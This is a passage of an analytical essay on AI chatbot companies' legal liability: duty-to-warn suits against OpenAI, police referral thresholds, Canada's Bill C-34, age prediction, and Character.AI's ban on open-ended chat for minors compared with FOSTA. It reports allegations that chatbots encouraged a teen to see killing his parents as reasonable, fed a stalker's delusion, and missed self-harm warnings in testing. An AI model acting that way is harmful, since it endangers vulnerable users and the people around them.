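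In September, OpenAI asked to move the cases to British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Canada's Supreme Court capped awards for pain and suffering in 1978, and the cap has since risen with inflation to more than C$400,000, so a move would probably also reduce what OpenAI could owe.

No court appears to have decided whether an AI company has a duty to warn. In the Connecticut case, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a federal suit while a similar one continued in state court. The ruling was procedural, but he observed that failure-to-warn claims depend on the specific risks a defendant knew about, according to the Daily Journal. OpenAI is also making its no-duty argument in a Florida suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says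 ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

A stalking victim's lawsuit in California may fit the plaintiffs' theory better than either shooting. She alleges that OpenAI had deactivated her stalker's account after flagging it for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons", but warned none of the people he named in his chats, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*. Her case would be closer to Tarasoff because the stalker allegedly named his targets.

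Research on therapists gives reason for caution about extending the duty. The economist Griffin Edwards compared states that adopted duty-to-warn laws at different times and estimated in 2014 that a mandatory duty raised homicides by about 5 percent, possibly because patients stopped confiding in therapists or therapists avoided dangerous patients. The figure is surprisingly large, since most killers are presumably not in therapy, and the method has the weaknesses of other comparisons between states. But chatbot users can leave even more easily than patients can. OpenAI says that after several cautious replies, Van Rootselaar complained about the newer versions and said she would use another AI model. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 percent, according to the company. If she did switch, OpenAI lost most of its chance to notice what she was planning.

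### What legislators have proposed

Canada's Safe Social Media Act, Bill C-34, would require chatbot services to interrupt a conversation immediately when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available, according to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026). Penalties could reach the greater of C$10 million or 3 percent of global revenue, and criminal fines could be higher. The bill was still in committee in early December, with amendments due in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

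The bill would not require companies to call the police. A company that has criteria for reporting dangerous users to the police would have to disclose them. Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, which campaigns against the bill, argues in the Epoch Times that vague duties and heavy penalties would push companies to report harmless users anyway. Some might, since a "crisis intervention service" could include the police. However, the penalty is for failing to interrupt a conversation, and software can interrupt one without informing anyone.

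Disclosure could even discourage referrals. Adelphi University lost in court partly because it had not followed its own published code. A company that publishes detailed criteria gives victims a similar standard to hold it to, so vague criteria, or none, would be safer for the company.

The European Union's Digital Services Act goes further than the Canadian bill. It requires services that host users' content to inform the authorities when they learn of information that makes them suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. It is unsettled whether a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosted content.

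### More than 200 referrals

On October 30, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company gave no figure for any earlier period and did not say which countries were involved or how many cases led to charges. Without an earlier figure, outsiders cannot tell whether referrals have risen since the shooting. The same announcement included new limits on what ChatGPT tells teenagers about weapons.

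O'Leary put ChatGPT's users in the hundreds of millions, so OpenAI referred at most about one user in a million that quarter. Many more users than that must write violent things to ChatGPT, if only in fiction. OpenAI evidently doesn't report everyone its software flags, unlike the banks in Takáts's model, which over-report when fines are high enough.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the steps that can lead to a police referral. Software flags a conversation, and trained staff read it in context and decide whether to dismiss it, ban the user or investigate further. Only a small share of cases reach the last stage, where mental health experts help with the difficult ones. OpenAI can make a referral even if the user has not mentioned a target, a method or a time.

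Suppose that 100 of a chatbot's 100 million users are planning an attack. Using strict criteria, the company reports 80 of them and one in every 100,000 other users, or about 1,080 people, 7 percent of them dangerous. Using looser criteria, it reports 90 of them and one in every 25,000 other users, or about 4,090 people, 2 percent of them dangerous. For each extra attacker, it reports about 300 more harmless people. That may be worthwhile if the police briefly visit each person, but much less so if they lock people up.

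Even a series of quarterly totals would not show the effect of loosening the criteria, because the number of users, the quality of the software and the amount of real danger also change. A request from the Canadian government could have produced better evidence. On March 5 the AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026). Applying the old and new criteria to the same conversations would isolate the effect of the change, but no result appears to be public. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but the first will cover July to December 2026, too late to show what the company did before the shooting.

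### The arrest in Brazil

OpenAI linked to two news reports to support its claim that referrals disrupt violent plots. One was about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. The other was about a farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. The authorities accuse him of using ChatGPT for two months to discuss murdering his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice.

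The farmer spent 54 days in custody before a court released him on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to keep away from his son. The police must have arrested him around June 20, so this referral was not among the 200 that OpenAI counted for July to September.

His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only what his client typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, the missing replies could show whether he was confessing a plan, writing fiction or following the chatbot's lead. OpenAI similarly accuses the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs of quoting Van Rootselaar's conversations selectively.

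No one knows whether the arrest saved a child or jailed a man for a fantasy. A trial may not settle it, because a conviction for threats would not prove that he would have carried them out. Uneven publicity also makes referrals hard to judge. A company can point to an arrest, and victims can point to an attack that nobody reported beforehand, but a harmless user visited by the police is unlikely to tell a reporter.

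### Reports of child sexual abuse

US law does require a company that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service to report it to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to the police. Since 2024, a large platform that knowingly and willfully fails to do so has faced fines of up to $850,000 for the first failure and $1 million for later ones. The law also shields companies from most lawsuits over their reports. Liability therefore falls almost entirely on companies that fail to report, and the threshold formula predicts that companies in this position will report on weak evidence.

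OpenAI made 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 for the first half of 2026, a rise of 69 percent. The fines were the same in both periods, so tougher penalties cannot explain the rise, though the company may have come to fear the existing ones more.

Several other causes are at least as likely: more people use ChatGPT, detection software may have improved, and there may be more abuse to report. Michelle DeLaune, the head of NCMEC, says in OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* that generative AI is accelerating child exploitation by lowering barriers and increasing its scale. The totals also overstate the number of offenders, because OpenAI may file several reports about one user or picture and counts its follow-up reports.

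At the 2026 rate, OpenAI files about 63,000 child abuse reports in three months, about 300 times its number of police referrals over violence. This is partly because the law requires companies to report child abuse, but abuse images are also easier to identify. They are illegal in themselves, and software can often recognize known ones by their digital fingerprints, while a violent message is usually legal and someone has to guess what its writer will do next. A law that punished companies for not reporting threats would therefore produce many more mistaken reports than the child abuse law does.

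Grossman, Pfefferkorn and other Stanford researchers found in 2024 that police already struggled to pick out the urgent tips among child abuse reports. Many reports lacked basic information about the offender, and some concerned images that people had shared as jokes or out of outrage. These faults fit Takáts's prediction about reports that take little effort to send and protect the sender from a penalty. They also fit the simpler explanation that platforms have automated reporting and spend too little on checking it.

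One of the faults can delay an investigation. If a platform does not state that an employee looked at a file before reporting it, the police may need a warrant to open it, because American courts limit how far officers can go beyond a private company's own search. A platform that lets software file the report meets its legal duty and saves the cost of a reviewer, but it leaves a detective who may have hundreds of other tips to apply for the warrant.

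## Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

A chatbot company can avoid judging individual users by refusing to serve a whole group of them. Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters that other users designed, did this in November 2025, when it ended open-ended chat for everyone under 18. If the company did this mainly to avoid lawsuits, its decision resembles a surgeon's refusal to operate on risky patients.

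### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after becoming intensely attached to a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI that October, along with Google, which had hired the company's founders and licensed its technology. Her claims included negligence, product liability and deceptive trade practices, according to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025). She argued that the chatbot's humanlike design and lack of safeguards contributed to her son's decline.

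The defendants argued that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage, and she allowed the product claims where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death. But it showed other families that a similar suit could survive a motion to dismiss.

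Two Texas families had already sued, alleging that a chatbot told a teenager that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time (Nolan, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*, 2025). In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and related ones on undisclosed terms, so no court decided whether the companies were liable. Kentucky sued Character.AI the same month, becoming the first state to bring a chatbot harm case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Pennsylvania sued in May over characters that claimed to be licensed doctors.

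### What the company gave as its reasons

Character.AI tried policing minors' use of open-ended chat before banning it. In December 2024, two months after Garcia sued, it introduced a more restrictive model for users under 18 and a reminder after an hour of continuous use. On October 29, 2025, it announced that it would limit minors to two hours of open-ended chat a day and end their access to it by November 25.

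Character.AI cited news reports and questions from regulators about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly", according to SiliconANGLE (2025). In a Mashable interview reposted by CCStartup, its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, denied that he was responding to specific safety concerns. He said the ban was "the right thing to do" while the long-term effects on teenagers remained unknown.

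Neither explanation mentions the lawsuits, but a company defending itself in court has good reason not to. The timing fits pressure from regulators and publicity at least as well as it fits the lawsuits. The ban came a year after Garcia sued and five months after Conway's ruling, but less than two months after the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbots and children. It also came a day after two senators announced a bill to keep AI companions away from minors.

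OpenAI faced the same inquiry and, since August 2025, a similar suit from the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. It kept serving minors, so legal and political pressure did not make withdrawal inevitable. The companies' products probably explain much of the difference. OpenAI can restrict emotional conversations and still help a pupil with algebra, but Character.AI's product was long conversations with characters.

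The ban was also financially easy for Character.AI. Anand said that fewer than 10 percent of about 20 million monthly users reported being under 18, according to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*. Hypothetically, if 2 million teenagers each brought in $2 a year, the company would earn $4 million from them, less than the cost of a single $5 million settlement. Whatever the real amounts, the company's calculation leaves out anything teenagers gain from the chats, because a teenager who loses an account has practically no legal claim.

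Despite the ban, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company blamed legal costs in part but said its business was unsustainable even without them. The winning bidder for the platform will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The buyer may have wanted to avoid the legal risk, but about 40 state attorneys general had also asked that the sale protect users' data.

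### How the companies guess a user's age

Character.AI's software estimates age partly from the kinds of characters a person chats with, according to TechYes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban*. TechBriefly (2025) reported that the company also uses Persona, an identity-verification firm, and may ask for a face scan or government ID if other methods fail.

OpenAI introduced age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. The signals it uses include how long an account has existed, when its owner is usually active and how use changes over time, according to Biometric Update. If the system cannot determine whether a user is an adult, it treats them as under 18, and an adult can reverse this by sending Persona a selfie, Android Authority reported. The estimate can also change later, so an adult who has used the ordinary version for months may be moved to the teenage one, according to OpenAI's *Age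 prediction in ChatGPT*.

Neither company appears to have published how many adults it wrongly restricts. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2026 that OpenAI's system had at one point mistaken about 12 percent of minors for adults. If 100 of 1,000 users were minors and the system also mistook 5 percent of adults for minors, it would restrict 88 minors and 45 adults, so about a third of the restricted users would be adults. The 5 percent is a guess, and a company that treats users of uncertain age as minors will wrongly restrict more adults in order to miss fewer minors.

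Selfies can't reliably show whether someone near 18 is an adult. When the US standards agency NIST tested face-based age estimation in 2024, the average error on visa photographs was about three years. Government ID is more reliable, but users have to trust someone to store it. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had accessed a contractor's system and may have exposed ID photographs of about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to appeal an age decision.

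An adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a teenager loses some features until a selfie confirms their age. The same mistake on Character.AI removes open-ended chat altogether. A ban therefore harms wrongly restricted adults more than a teenage version does, even if both companies make the same number of mistakes.

### OpenAI's narrower limits

In August 2026 OpenAI began moving every user it identified as under 18 into ChatGPT for Teens, which avoids romantic language and does not imply that it has feelings (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). On October 30 it added a further restriction, under which ChatGPT will withhold practical details of weapons and security systems from teenagers, even if they ask innocently and nothing on the account suggests that they mean to hurt anyone (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). Here OpenAI is avoiding a subject instead of a user group, and a 16-year-old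 who hunts or studies computer security will be worse off.

Other changes also apply to adults. ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks and can end a chat in which someone seems to be fixating on violence. OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats. The company announced these limits while defending itself against the Tumbler Ridge suits, but also alongside its figures on police referrals and after months of political pressure, so it is hard to tell from the timing which of these influenced the decision.

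Policing teenagers' use has not worked well so far, judging by a test of ChatGPT by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. Its testers tried more than 4,000 prompts, some of them before the teenage version launched. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) reports that a tester posing as a 13-year-old discussed self-harm for 15 minutes on an account linked to a parent, who received no alert. Conversations of up to an hour about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder also triggered no alert. Some other safeguards worked. Fowler, whose institute at Common Sense Media ran the test, concluded that OpenAI should limit ChatGPT to adults until it fixes these faults.

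### What teenagers lost, and where they went

Teenagers could no longer have open-ended chats with characters, but they could still use the app to make videos and stories with them and to read their old chats. Kentucky objects that this still allowed too much. In the state's complaint, the Attorney General alleges that a new feature called Stories let minors set up explicit and romantic scenarios between bots.

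No published study appears to have followed the teenagers Character.AI cut off. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several families suing the company, welcomed the ban but told Fortune that the company had not addressed the psychological effect of suddenly cutting off young people who had become emotionally dependent. The closest evidence comes from Replika, a companion app for adults that removed erotic role-play in 2023. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School found that users mourned the companion they had known as if they had lost somebody. Teenagers might react more strongly than Replika's adult users or recover faster.

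Minors may also have lost some comfort. Common Sense Media notes at least two studies suggesting that AI companions can ease loneliness, but warns that the evidence for such claims is weak.

Repeating a Pew Research Center survey could show where the teenagers went. A few weeks before the ban, Pew surveyed Americans aged 13 to 17, and 9 percent said they used Character.AI, while 59 percent used ChatGPT. That 9 percent is nearly 2 million people in the United States alone, about as many minors as the company counted worldwide, so many teenagers had probably not given their real age (though some of Pew's respondents may have used the app only rarely). If a repeat survey found that use of Character.AI had barely fallen, the age checks would be failing. If use had collapsed while smaller companion apps grew, the ban would have moved teenagers to those apps instead of protecting them.

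### FOSTA and the sites that closed

Fear of liability led to avoidance on a larger scale in 2018, when Congress passed FOSTA. The law narrowed Section 230 in sex trafficking cases and made it a federal crime to run a website with intent to promote or facilitate another person's prostitution, punishable by up to ten years in prison. The Senate passed it on March 21. Two days later, before President Trump had signed the bill, the classified advertising site Craigslist took down its American personal ads, which many people used for ordinary dating. It said it could not take the risk without jeopardizing its other services.

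Reddit closed several forums about escorts the same week. Pounced.org, a small dating site for furries (fans of animal characters with human traits), shut down because its volunteers could not take on the legal risk. The FBI seized Backpage, the largest site for sex ads, on April 6, before FOSTA took effect, and prosecutors relied on older laws. Its closure is still often attributed to FOSTA.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in June 2021 that prosecutors had charged the new crime only once in nearly three years. No court had awarded a victim damages under the law. Prosecutors told the auditors that they had succeeded with racketeering and money laundering charges and did not need the new one.

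If prosecutors rarely use a law, it may have been a smaller threat than websites feared, or it may have deterred everyone prosecutors would have charged. The auditors' other findings count against the second explanation, because sex ads had spread across many sites, some of them hosted abroad, and prosecutors still had targets. The spread also made it harder for the police to find victims and gather evidence.

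For *Erased* (2020), Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf of the sex workers' collective Hacking//Hustling surveyed 98 sex workers online and 38 who worked on the street. About 72 percent of the online group said their finances had become less stable after FOSTA and the loss of Backpage, and about a third reported more violence from clients. The survey recruited people through activist networks, had no comparison group, and cannot separate the effects of the law from those of the seizure of Backpage. Its results fit earlier work by economists Scott Cunningham, Gregory DeAngelo and John Tripp, who estimated that homicides of women fell by 10 to 17 percent in cities where Craigslist opened a section for erotic services in the 2000s. They suggest this happened because sex workers could screen clients and work indoors. The estimated effect is surprisingly large, like others based on rare deaths.

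### Avoidance, or a dangerous product withdrawn?

Avoidance harms the people turned away if they needed the service and cannot replace it with something as safe. The three cases differ on both points.

| | Surgeon who refuses risky patients | Craigslist's personal ads | Character.AI's chats with minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of the service | Often large and well measured | Dating, and possibly safer sex work | Uncertain |
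| Likely substitute | Another licensed surgeon, perhaps far away | Other sites, some of them abroad | Other chatbots, some with fewer safeguards |
| Legal claim for those turned away | Rarely | None | Practically none |

The medical parallel therefore holds for the incentive, since surgeons and chatbot companies both avoid blame by refusing service. It is weak for the harm, because a patient refused an operation may die, and nobody has shown that losing a companion chatbot does comparable harm to a teenager.

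The case for withdrawal starts from that uncertainty. A teenager can recover from losing an account but not from suicide. Anand pointed out that OpenAI had acknowledged that long conversations can become unpredictable, so filtering individual messages may not make them safe. A company also cannot easily tell which lonely 14-year-old is in danger, and Fowler's test suggests that even a much richer company misses clear warnings. Making companies pay for the harm their products do is supposed to drive products off the market when they do more harm than good. If open-ended companion chat for minors does more harm than good, fear of lawsuits produced the right result, whatever Character.AI's motives.

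Critics object that withdrawal lets a company leave the product unchanged. Jain said the features that create emotional dependence remain in place for adults. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* argues that a Senate bill barring minors from AI companions would likewise let companies operate freely as long as they kept children out. The group, which campaigns for free expression online, prefers a separate, safer model for minors. California took a similar approach in October 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that requires suicide-prevention procedures and suggested breaks for child users every three hours. He also vetoed a stricter bill that he thought could shut minors out of AI altogether.

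Character.AI had offered a safer model for most of a year before it abandoned that approach, which weakens the critics' case for making companion apps safer instead of banning minors from open-ended chat. Their point about adults is harder to answer, since a 19-year-old can become as dependent on a chatbot as a 17-year-old, and the ban gave the company no new reason to protect adult users.
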